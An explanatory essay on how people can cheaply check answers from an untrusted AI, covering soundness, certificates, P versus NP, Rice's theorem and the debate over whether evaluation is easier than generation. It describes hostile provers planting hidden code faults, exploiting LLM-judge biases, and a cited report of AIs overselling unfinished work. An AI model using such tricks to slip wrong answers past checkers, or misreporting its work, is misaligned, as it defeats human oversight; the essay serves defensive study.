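# Which tasks let us cheaply check an untrusted AI's answers

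## What it means to check an answer you cannot trust

In computer science, verification means deciding whether a proposed answer to a problem is correct. It often takes far less work than finding the answer. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, the mathematical consultant John D. Cook gives the example of someone who multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and shares only the product. Recovering the two primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second, because it only requires multiplying them and comparing the result with the product. This check works even if the pair comes from an AI system that has a long record of mistakes or was built to deceive.

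Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, increasingly give people arguments they could not have produced themselves, such as long derivations or audits of schedules. A person can read such an argument in full and still have no grounds for accepting its conclusion.

In complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, the prover supplies an answer and any accompanying evidence. Here, the prover is the AI. The verifier is the person or program that decides whether to accept the answer, and it has much less computing power or time than the prover.

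Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to find the answer, to produce evidence for it, and to check that evidence. The work of producing evidence is easy to overlook because in the simplest cases, such as the two primes, the answer is its own evidence. But if an AI answers "yes" when asked whether some enormous number is prime, nobody can check the answer just by looking at it. Cook notes that proving a large number prime takes a lot of computation, though the prover can package the result as a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a fast verifier can confirm without going back to the prover. If producing the evidence takes too much computation, even an honest prover cannot supply it, and the verifier has only the answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* that the verifier must also do less work than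 an honest prover, since otherwise it could do the prover's computation itself.

### A map of sixty regions

Suppose a map has 60 regions, each in one piece, and every region must be given one of three colours so that no two neighbours match. Regions that meet only at a corner do not count as neighbours. There are 3⁶⁰ ways to assign the colours, or about 4 × 10²⁸. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need more than a trillion years to try them all.

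Suppose an AI gives the verifier a colouring. The verifier checks that it uses only three colours and that the regions on either side of each border have different colours. A flat map of *n* regions has at most 3*n* − 6 pairs of neighbours (for *n* of 3 or more), so 60 regions give at most 174 borders. At five seconds per border, a person can check them all by hand in about 15 minutes. The AI doesn't need to supply any other evidence, because the colouring itself shows that three colours are enough.

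The figure of 3⁶⁰ overstates the work of finding a colouring. A sensible program doesn't try every colouring. It colours one region, rules out that colour for the neighbours and backs up when it gets stuck, which normally takes well under a second on a map this small. But the number of possible colourings grows much faster than the number of borders. Each extra region triples the number of colourings and raises the maximum number of borders by three, so a map of 120 regions has about 1.8 × 10⁵⁷ colourings and at most 354 borders. Clever search makes the work of finding a colouring grow more slowly, but nobody has found a method that keeps that growth modest on every map.

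"Find a three-colouring of this map" is a search problem. "Does this map have a three-colouring?" is a decision problem, one with a yes-or-no answer. Theorists mostly work with decision problems because they are simpler to reason about. For map colouring, this matters little, because a program that decides whether a partly coloured map can be completed can also be used to find a colouring. If the map has a three-colouring, we can find one with at most 120 runs of the program. We colour the regions one at a time, testing red and then green, and use blue if neither leaves a map that can be completed.

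The two forms differ a good deal, though, for a person dealing with an untrusted AI. The person can't check a bare "yes" without a colouring, so it is better to ask for the colouring itself. A "no" is harder to check. Sometimes there is a short proof, such as four regions that all border one another, which a verifier can confirm by checking six borders. But nobody knows a form of evidence for "no" that is short for every map.

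### P, NP and the question between them

*P ?= NP*, a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, defines the main terms. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds the length of the input raised to some fixed power. P is the class of decision problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" has a reasonably short proof that a computer can verify in polynomial time. Map colouring is in NP because a valid colouring serves as the proof. Everything in P is also in NP, because a verifier that can work out the answer quickly needs no proof. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

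Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. Specialists disagree about how near a proof is. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), expects none in his lifetime "by man or machine". Eight days earlier, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that theorists had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this result raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%.

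Whether P equals NP matters little to someone who already holds an answer. Checking a colouring is fast either way, and a fast algorithm for NP would make finding one fast too. The exception is a group of protocols that rely on cryptography to stop the prover cheating, because such an algorithm would break most cryptography. The question is also narrower than people sometimes assume. According to Aaronson's survey, it concerns only the kind of creativity whose products a computer program can quickly verify, and nobody has such a program for great plays.

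### Why "untrusted" raises the standard

Amit and colleagues imagine a student, Bob, who cannot solve an algebra problem and asks a language model, which answers 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and he has to decide whether to believe this answer.

The score is the share of questions in some collection that the model got right. Bob's question did not come from that collection, and he picked it because it was hard, so the model's success rate on questions like it may be well below 90%. Even if the score were representative, one answer in ten would be wrong, and Bob would have no way to tell which. Asking for an explanation may not help, since the model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer. If the model has some reason to mislead, whether from its training or from whoever controls it, its errors could be concentrated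 on the questions that matter.

Theorists therefore hold the checking procedure to a standard that does not depend on the prover's record. It has two parts. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a correct answer when an honest prover supports it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a wrong answer with high probability, whatever the prover does. In Amit and colleagues' version, soundness comes with a number *s*, the soundness error. For every prover, every question and every wrong answer,

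Pr[the verifier accepts] ≤ *s*.

The probability comes from the verifier's random choices during the check, not from which questions people tend to ask. The soundness bound holds even for provers that have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the verifier works, though they cannot foresee its random choices. A verifier can trivially achieve completeness alone by accepting every answer, or soundness alone by rejecting every answer.

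The two standards can give very different results on the map. Checking all 174 borders has a soundness error of zero. Suppose a verifier checks only 20 of them, chosen at random. A careless prover might leave 20 bad borders scattered over the map, and the verifier would miss all of them only about 7% of the time. A hostile prover would leave a single bad border. The verifier would miss it with probability 154/174, or 89%, which is the procedure's soundness error. To bring that below 1%, the verifier would have to check 173 of the 174 borders. Spot checks work against a hostile prover only when something forces an error to show up in many places.

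A checker can also be another language model, but its quality is again usually measured by an average. Zhang and colleagues warn that averages can hide systematic failures. Models acting as judges agree well with human preferences overall, yet they favour answers based on their length, their position on the page or whether the same model wrote them. A prover could exploit such a bias to get wrong answers accepted. Zhang and colleagues therefore say a model may serve as a checker only where someone can bound its chance of passing a false claim for every strategy the prover might use.

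Soundness does not make the prover any better. Amit and colleagues train models to prove their answers to a fixed verifier, and the models' success rate is still an average over questions. A model that convinces the verifier on 80% of questions, with a soundness error of 1%, is right on at least 79% of them. On the other 20%, the verifier may reject some correct answers, which wastes the user's time but does not lead them to act on a false answer.

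So far the verifier could do every check alone. Some checks also need an oracle, a source of answers that the verifier can question but not inspect, such as a human expert's judgement or a large database. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider a long legal contract drafted by an AI. The contract is correct if a human would approve every passage, but having a human read every passage costs too much. They count the verifier's questions to the oracle separately from its running time. For many real tasks the questions cost more, because a lawyer's time is more expensive than computing.

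### Families of problems and single questions

P and NP classify infinite families of questions by how the work grows with size, so the classification doesn't apply to a single question. For any particular map that has a three-colouring, for example, there is a program that finds one instantly by just printing it. That program exists even if nobody knows which one it is.

Results on 3-SAT from October 2026 show how wide the gap between a problem family and its instances can be. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula, built from clauses of at most three variables each, can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps for *n* variables. Faster methods existed, but they also took exponential time, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every method does. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time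 Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, and OpenAI published its own refutation. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that P versus NP remains open because the new methods still take more than polynomial time. Szeider then calculated, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility until the input reaches 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it is still an exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

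Problems that are hard in theory can also be easy in practice. Fortnow writes on Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers work perfectly well on the problems people actually have, since a family of problems counts as hard even if only a few of its members are. A polynomial-time algorithm, meanwhile, can be slow. Aaronson concedes in the survey that 1.0000001ⁿ steps would be better than *n*¹⁰⁰⁰ for any practical *n*, but adds that such cases are rare and that polynomial time has mostly gone together with practical speed. Even small powers are a problem for a human verifier. A check that takes *n*³ steps needs a billion steps on an input of length 1,000, which a laptop can do easily but a person can't feasibly do.

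Knowing that a task belongs to a hard family gives only weak evidence about a particular instance. It does not show that the AI failed to find a right answer, or even that finding one was difficult. Soundness does apply to each instance, because it is a claim about every question and every wrong answer.

A verifier can start with the acceptance condition, the statement that must be true for the answer to count as correct, and leave the problem's complexity class until later. Many real requests arrive without such a condition, and much of the dispute over whether checking is easier than producing concerns these requests. Once the condition is written down, the next step is to look for a certificate, which gives the most assurance for the least work. If no certificate exists, or the AI can't feasibly produce one, the verifier may be able to run randomised tests or ask the AI random questions,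 and accept a small, known chance of error. If that fails too, the verifier has to use an imperfect checker, such as a set of software tests or a second model, and work out how reliable its approval is.

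## Deciding what would count as a correct answer

How hard it is to check an AI's answer depends on the acceptance condition, meaning what the answer must satisfy to count as correct. Suppose a business asks an AI to plan a delivery route past 40 addresses. If the route must visit every address and cover less than 120 kilometres, anyone can check it by ticking off the addresses and adding up the distances, which might take ten minutes. If it must be the shortest route there is, there are about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible orders to compare. If it must cut next year's fuel bill, nobody will know whether it does until next year. If it must be "the best route for the business", the owner may be unable to say what that involves, which would make the route impossible to check.

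Most acceptance conditions belong to one of these four kinds or combine several of them.

| Kind of condition | The claim | Everyday example | Technical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Here is an object with this property" | A completed sudoku grid | An input that makes a program crash |
| All-cases | "Nothing breaks this" or "nothing better exists" | A contract has no loopholes | A program has no security holes |
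| Wait-and-see | "This will turn out to be true" | A new diet will make people healthier | A sealant will last 30 years |
| Unstated | "This is what I want", when nobody can say what that means | This is the best refrigerator for me | An app does what its customer wants, when the customer has only a vague idea |

To check an example condition, the verifier only has to examine the object it is given. This usually takes little work, but not always. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them.

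An all-cases condition is much easier to refute than to confirm. A single bad case refutes it, and the claim that a bad case exists is an example condition. A reviewer might confirm in ten minutes that a program has a particular security hole, but never be able to confirm that it has none.

Wait-and-see conditions can take very little effort to propose. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to suggest and years to test on a general population. Waiting helps only if someone can trace the outcome back to the answer. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), describes a hundred workers building an expensive one-off product that works only if all of them do their parts correctly. If it fails, a worker who made one small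 component can't tell, even afterwards, whether that component was at fault.

### Whether evaluation is easier than generation

Jan Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that "evaluation is easier than generation" is a very general principle. If it holds for research, people can hand the research to AI and spend their time judging the results. Leike draws his evidence from computer science and everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play at that level, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Employers judge their staff's work in far less time than the work took.

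For his main example in the 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike imagines a language model that writes an entire codebase, which is too much for a person to review reliably. A second model then points to a line and gives an input on which the code goes wrong. A person can confirm that report much more easily than they could have found the bug. Leike adds that the person and the second model together might still miss some problems.

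Leike also names exceptions, where checking an answer is harder than producing one. It is easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a scribble is your signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Leike also warns that answers built to deceive may be a lot harder to evaluate than ordinary ones.

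Wei makes a related claim about training. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
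5. It is easy to rank solutions from better to worse.

These conditions suit training, where a program grades an enormous number of attempts. Someone checking a single answer can spend an hour on it and doesn't need to rank it against others. But they do need the check to be sound, which Wei's fourth condition doesn't guarantee.

Some of Wei's examples are also harder to check than they look. He writes that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years to build, but that any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that the photos load, but using the site doesn't show whether a stranger could read other people's private messages, because that protection has to hold in all cases.

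In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth objects to the principle itself. He thinks people who study P versus NP get the intuition from NP, which by definition contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check. In his view, they have learned only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

That objection weakens the argument from complexity theory but not the everyday evidence. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under Wentworth's post that most people get the intuition from experiences like reviewing papers, catching fraud and trying out software. Wentworth answered that people mostly outsource the work they can check, so everyday experience is a biased sample. He added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. Christiano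 responded that nobody could write papers to that standard either, and he argued that a meaningful chance of catching a fault is enough to delegate work.

Both sides use shopping as an example. Leike says that buyers can tell which smartphone they prefer. Wentworth says that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Both can be right, because "I prefer this phone to that one" only compares two phones, while "this phone has no flaw I would pay to remove" is a claim about every flaw the phone might have. Leike himself notes that nutritional supplements often lack the ingredients on the label, because buyers would need expensive laboratory equipment to find out.

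### The halting example

Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Writing one is easy, for example a program that prints "hello". But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If a program could always predict halting, someone could write a second program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted.

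The comparison is somewhat uneven because the writer can choose an easy program that halts, while the verifier has to handle any program it is given. Commenters on Wentworth's post also noticed that "generation" here means making up any object with the right property, whereas in P versus NP it means solving a problem that someone else has set. When the problem is a fixed yes-or-no question, checking an answer can't be harder than answering the question, since the verifier could just answer it too.

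Suppose a verifier asks an AI for a program that halts. The AI sends one that works through every possible proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and stops if it finds a contradiction. Mathematicians expect the program to run forever, but the axioms can't prove that it will if they are consistent. Christiano answers that the verifier can just say "try again". He compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile that arrives is only a millionth of an inch over, the customer can ask for a taller one instead of finding a better ruler.

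The verifier can use a fixed rule to decide which programs to accept as halting. One commenter suggests accepting only programs with no loops and no functions that call themselves. In a simple language, such a program must run out of instructions and halt, so the rule has a soundness error of zero, but it excludes most useful programs. A looser rule could also allow loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Both rules reject many programs that do halt, but this does little harm because an honest AI can send one that more clearly halts.

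Wentworth doubts that "try again" works against an adversary, who will look for programs that fool the verifier rather than send one that seems doubtful. In C, for example, a loop that appears to run ten times can run forever if another line secretly resets its counter. A person who accepts whatever looks obvious could miss that line, but an automated checker that bans such resets would reject it. The adversary can therefore benefit from choosing hard cases when the check relies on a person's impression, but not when it follows a sound rule.

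Christiano accepts that a trick might get past one reader, but he expects that someone else could point it out and the reader would then see it. He said that counterexamples would be more helpful than general arguments. Wentworth replied that the lack of known counterexamples is very weak evidence, because people would mostly miss hard-to-recognise flaws even if they were common. Christiano answered that researchers could measure this by looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to notice, and that in software they could settle disputes by carrying out the attack. He had also looked at some entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

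Another commenter raised a problem that remains even if Christiano is right about this. An AI that reports real flaws helps people fix them, but when it stops reporting, the verifier has no flaw to confirm. To treat the AI's silence as approval, the verifier needs some reason to think the AI would have found and reported any remaining flaw.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result about halting to nearly every other property of a program's behaviour, meaning the output it gives, if any, for each input. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. "Squares its input" and "never outputs a negative number" are two such properties.

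The proof shows that a tool for deciding any such property could also be used to decide whether programs halt. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program squares its input. To find out whether some program A halts, write a new program that first runs A and then returns the square of its own input. The new program squares its input if A halts, and never returns anything if A runs forever. Using the tool on the new program would therefore tell us whether A halts, but Turing showed that no program can always determine this. A similar construction works for the other behavioural properties.

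This rules out a universal bug detector, one that takes any program and any specification (an acceptance condition precise enough for a machine to test or prove) and always answers correctly. Many checks are still possible, partly because the theorem doesn't cover how a program reaches its output. *Rice's theorem*, an article on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of checking whether a program halts within five steps, which anyone can do by running it for five steps.

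The theorem also allows a tool that sometimes gives no definite answer. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato define a verifier as a procedure that takes a program and a statement about it and answers "true" or "don't know". It is sound if every "true" is correct. They prove a version of Rice's theorem for such verifiers. Apart from trivial cases, a sound verifier of program behaviour must answer "don't know" to some true statements. The programmer can then rewrite the program more plainly or add a proof.

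Cousot and colleagues also give a precise version of Leike's principle for this setting. They compare checking a given statement, such as "the output is always between 1 and 5", with finding a true statement. Any tool that finds statements can be turned into a checker that proves just as much. When there are infinitely many possible statements, no general method turns checkers into equally powerful finders. When the list is finite, a finder can run a reasonable checker on every statement. So an AI that states exactly what its program guarantees has already done the finding and leaves us only the checking, even though Rice's theorem applies to both tasks.

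The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs, and it allows languages in which every program is safe by design. Websites use a simple form of such a language. As a commenter under Wentworth's post explains, it is hard to verify that arbitrary HTML, the code behind web pages, is harmless. Most sites therefore make users write posts in a restricted format such as Markdown, which gives them less control over how their posts look.

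Ordinary code from an untrusted AI, with no proof and no restrictions, is much harder to check. If the code might be dangerous to run, the verifier can't try it out. Leike accepts that in this case rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

### When nobody can state the condition

In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that most real-world problems are outside NP, and his first example is shopping for a refrigerator. He wants the one that is best by his own long-term values. To put this in NP, he would have to write a test that a fridge passes exactly when it is the best one, and he has no idea how. He says a perfect simulation of him wouldn't help, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses matches his long-term values. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that one fridge was best, he couldn't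 tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right.

Another commenter objected that this example has nothing to do with NP. In complexity theory, a problem is a precise question, even if answering it would take longer than the age of the universe. For example, counting the ways to make a logical formula true is probably not in NP, but it can be done slowly by trying every assignment and counting those that work. Nobody can describe even a slow method for finding Wentworth's fridge. If he could write down a formula that scored each fridge by his values, the problem would be easy, because he could score every fridge in the shop and take the highest.

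The objection is right, so the shopper should first work out what to ask for. Until then, more computing power or a cleverer proof won't help. Leike doubts that society has done this for some much larger questions. In his 2023 talk, he said he didn't know whether anyone has a good system for working out what good economic policy is.

Sometimes the condition for a correct answer can be stated, but only with a lot of work. Wentworth imagines hiring a contractor who returns a large piece of C code. Existing tools can prove that code meets a specification, but he expects that writing the specification would take at least as much work as writing the code, even if he understood what he wanted well enough to try.

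### Changing the condition

A verifier who can't check the condition they care about can often check a related one instead. Each substitution gives something up.

The simplest way to make an answer checkable is to ask for "good enough" instead of "best". For example, the claim to check changes from "no shorter route exists" to "this route is under 120 kilometres". The owner then doesn't learn how much shorter a route could be, though sometimes the prover can supply a certificate that nothing better exists. Wei describes a geometry problem for AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions and scores them. The task is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. A program can quickly measure any arrangement the system proposes and compare it with the record. This can show that the arrangement is smaller than every earlier one, but not that it is the smallest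 possible.

With the same approach, the refrigerator shopper can check that the fridge is at most 60 centimetres wide, uses less than 150 kilowatt-hours a year and costs less than $900. These checks don't cover anything else the shopper cares about. An honest seller will probably offer something reasonable anyway, but a hostile one could meet all three requirements with a fridge that is unbearably noisy.

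A test suite, a fixed set of inputs with the correct outputs, replaces the criterion "this program works on every input" with "it works on these inputs". Wei sees this as doing some of the work of checking in advance, because someone writes the tests once and can then use them on any number of programs. The verifier loses any guarantee about other inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. A million tests cover about one input in 18 trillion. They may well catch an honest mistake that affects many inputs, but they will almost certainly miss a fault that a hostile author has planted to affect only one.

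The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Testing v. informal reasoning*, objects to people who conclude from this that informal reasoning matters more than testing. The objection has some merit for an untrusted program, because informal reasoning can also miss a planted fault, and a failed test at least gives the verifier a definite reason to reject the program.

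The verifier can also require evidence along with the answer. A verifier who sees only a huge number has no practical way to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes, but can do so if the AI also sends the primes and a certificate that each is prime. Similarly, the verifier can require an AI that claims a program halts on every input to send a proof. Requiring evidence means rejecting correct answers that arrive without it, and an honest AI has to do extra work or restrict itself to programs it can prove things about.

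Conditions that can only be checked much later, or that nobody has written down, usually need a stand-in. A 12-week trial can measure whether a diet lowers blood pressure, but not whether people on it live longer. For work that is hard to define, such as some research, *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) suggests writing a scoring guide, having AI systems optimise for it, and refining it until it is hard to exploit. Leike also reports that he and his colleagues had made little progress on supervising "hard fuzzy tasks", despite concentrating on them for much of 2025. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell unfinished work, and attributes this mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. An AI trained on a scoring guide has practised scoring well on it, so its high score is weaker evidence of good work than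 the same score from someone who has never seen the guide.

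## Asking for a short certificate

When an AI claims that something exists, the natural evidence is an example. An AI that says a number can be factored should send the factors, and one that says there is a delivery route under 120 kilometres should send the route. If it says a logical formula can be made true, it should send a satisfying assignment, which is a choice of true or false for each variable that makes the formula true. The verifier must test this evidence against its own copy of the question, because an AI could send a correct factorisation of a slightly different number.

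### Factoring RSA-896

RSA-896 is a 270-digit product of two primes that the security company RSA published as a challenge. Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, found the primes on 19 September 2026 with the company's AI, Claude, which adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics chips (GPUs). *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints both factors, which have 135 digits each. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one GPU would do in 30 years.

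Checking the result takes one multiplication. By hand, this means 18,225 single-digit products, which would take about 15 hours at three seconds each, plus the additions. A laptop needs less than a microsecond, compared with 30 GPU-years, or about 950 million seconds, to find the factors. A reader can check the last three digits right away. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391. That would catch most copying errors, but a hostile prover could easily pick two wrong numbers with the right endings, so the verifier needs the whole product.

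The acceptance condition also has to rule out the factors 1 and RSA-896, since their product is also RSA-896. Confirming that both factors are prime requires a separate check.

None of this depends on how anyone found the factors. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, records that Eric Lu had factored a smaller challenge number, RSA-260, sixteen days earlier. Hall (2026), in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, asks whether Lu used only "good old pencil and paper". The factors are correct either way, but they aren't evidence that he did.

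A certificate can also be easy to check but too hard for the prover to find. A laptop could check the factors of RSA-2048 in microseconds, but Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considers finding them still beyond ordinary, non-quantum computers.

### Turning a bare "yes" into evidence

The method of colouring a map one region at a time, using a program that only answers yes or no, also works for logical formulas. Suppose a host has four rules for a dinner:

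1. Ann or Ben must come.
2. If Ann comes, Cat must come.
3. Ann and Cat can't both come.
4. Ben and Cat can't both come.

The host asks a solver whether any guest list satisfies the four rules, and it answers yes. The host then asks about one guest at a time. The solver answers that no valid list includes Ann, so the host leaves Ann out. It answers that a valid list can include Ben without Ann, so the host adds Ben. It answers that Cat can't join Ben, so the host leaves Cat out. The host can then check the resulting list, which contains only Ben, against the rules.

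In general, a formula with *n* variables takes *n* questions after the first. For 100 guests that is 100 questions, although there are about 10³⁰ possible lists. A similar method works for factoring. A verifier could find the smaller factor of RSA-896 in at most 448 questions by asking whether it has a factor between 2 and some limit, and halving the range each time.

If no list satisfies the rules and the solver answers yes anyway, the host always catches it, because the final list will break a rule whatever the solver answers afterwards. If a good list does exist, a false answer along the way may lead to a bad list, which the host rejects, or to a different good one, which does no harm. In the example, the host would catch a solver that falsely allowed Ann, because the list would break rule 2 or rule 3, depending on what the solver said about Cat.

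The method fails if the solver falsely answers "no" to the first question, because the host then has no list to build and nothing to check.

### Evidence for "no"

The class coNP contains the decision problems in which every "no" has a short proof that a computer can verify in polynomial time. Some problems have short evidence for both answers. If a map can be coloured with two colours so that neighbouring regions differ, the colouring proves it. If it can't, *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) suggests asking for a ring of an odd number of regions, each bordering the next. The colours would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of regions. The two factors of the number RSA-896, with certificates that both are prime, prove that it has no factor smaller than both of them except 1, because a number has only one prime factorisation.

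Most theorists believe that no form of evidence is short in every case where a map cannot be three-coloured or a formula cannot be satisfied. If they are right, NP and coNP are different classes. Proving that the two differ would also prove P ≠ NP.

In practice, solvers can still write a proof log, a list of conclusions that ends in a contradiction. Suppose the host adds a fifth rule, that if Ben comes, Cat must come. Now no guest list works, and the log needs only three lines: "Ann can't come", "Ben can't come" and "contradiction". The checker tests each line by assuming the opposite and following what the rules force. If Ann comes, rule 2 requires Cat and rule 3 forbids Cat, so the first line holds. Rules 4 and 5 do the same for Ben. With both out, rule 1 fails. The checker doesn't have to search, and the result doesn't depend on how the solver found the lines.

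### A proof of 200 terabytes

*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) used a proof log to settle a problem for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100. The question was whether the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. The paper showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split this way, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 can't.

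The "yes" at 7,824 comes with a split that a computer can check in a second. For the "no" at 7,825, the solver divided the problem into a million cases and took about 35,000 hours of processor time. Its log was almost 200 terabytes, and checking it took about 16,000 hours. Because the log was too large to share, Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate it in about 13,000 hours. Regenerating and checking the log therefore takes about 29,000 hours, not much less than solving the problem.

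This certificate saves little work, but it removes the need to trust the solver, which matters because the solver was complicated and specially tuned. Heule and colleagues estimated that the job would have taken 300,000 hours with the solver's standard settings. They adjusted the settings by hand, and others can use the log to check the result without checking whether those adjustments were sound.

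An AI's explanation can be short and correct and still leave out the part that needs evidence. For example, every valid split of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't join either group. Anyone can check the two sums of squares in a minute, but the hard part is proving that every valid split places these four numbers this way.

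### Why some proofs have to be long

The lines in the dinner log are shorthand for steps in a proof system called resolution. Resolution has one rule, which lets us conclude "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". In 1985, the computer scientist Armin Haken proved that some simple facts have only enormous proofs in this system.

Haken's example was the pigeonhole principle, which states that *n* + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. For ten holes, the formula has 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and 561 clauses. A person can count the pigeons and see that the formula can't be satisfied. Resolution has no direct way to count, and Haken showed that its shortest proof grows exponentially with the number of holes. A solver that reasons only by resolution therefore also takes exponentially long.

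The obstacle here is the proof system, since the pigeonhole principle has short proofs in other systems. Extended resolution, which can introduce new variables as abbreviations, proves it in polynomially many steps. Heule and colleagues note that DRAT, the log format they used, is just as powerful. DRAT accepts some lines that don't follow from the rules, as long as adding them can't make a solvable problem unsolvable. In the Pythagorean problem, for instance, the two groups are interchangeable, so the log can include a line that puts 2,520 in the first group.

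A verifier who receives an unmanageably long log can ask for a shorter proof in a stronger system, including one that a proof assistant can check. This won't always help unless NP equals coNP, because only then could a system with a fast checker have short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula.

### Proving that nothing better exists

"This is the best plan" is an all-cases claim, but for one large group of problems it has a short certificate. Suppose a workshop earns $300 per table and $200 per chair. It can make at most four pieces of furniture a day and has wood for at most three tables. With *x* tables and *y* chairs, and money in hundreds of dollars, the problem is to maximise 3*x* + 2*y* subject to

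*x* + *y* ≤ 4 and *x* ≤ 3.

An AI answers that the workshop should make three tables and one chair, for a value of 11. The verifier can easily confirm that this plan obeys both limits and earns 11. To show that no plan earns more, the AI sends two multipliers, 2 for the first limit and 1 for the second. Adding twice the first limit to the second gives

2(*x* + *y*) + *x* ≤ 2 × 4 + 3, or 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11.

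The left side equals the workshop's earnings, so no plan can earn more than 11. Suppose a dishonest AI recommended two tables and two chairs, which earn 10. It would need multipliers to prove that no plan earns more than 10, but none exist, because three tables and one chair earn 11. The verifier also has to check that no multiplier is negative, since multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

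This works for every linear program, a problem whose goal and limits are all sums of variables times fixed numbers. Finding the best multipliers is itself a linear program, called the dual. For the workshop, the dual is to minimise 4*u* + 3*v* with *u* + *v* ≥ 3, *u* ≥ 2 and neither multiplier negative. The strong duality theorem guarantees that if the original problem has a best value, the dual has the same one. An honest prover can therefore always find multipliers that prove its answer is optimal.

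Commercial solvers need this kind of check too. McConnell and colleagues report that popular ones sometimes fail because they round numbers during the calculation. They also describe an old version of the mathematics program Mathematica that returned 2 when asked for the smallest *x* satisfying both *x* = 1 and *x* = 2. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0 = 1, which is a certificate that no answer exists.

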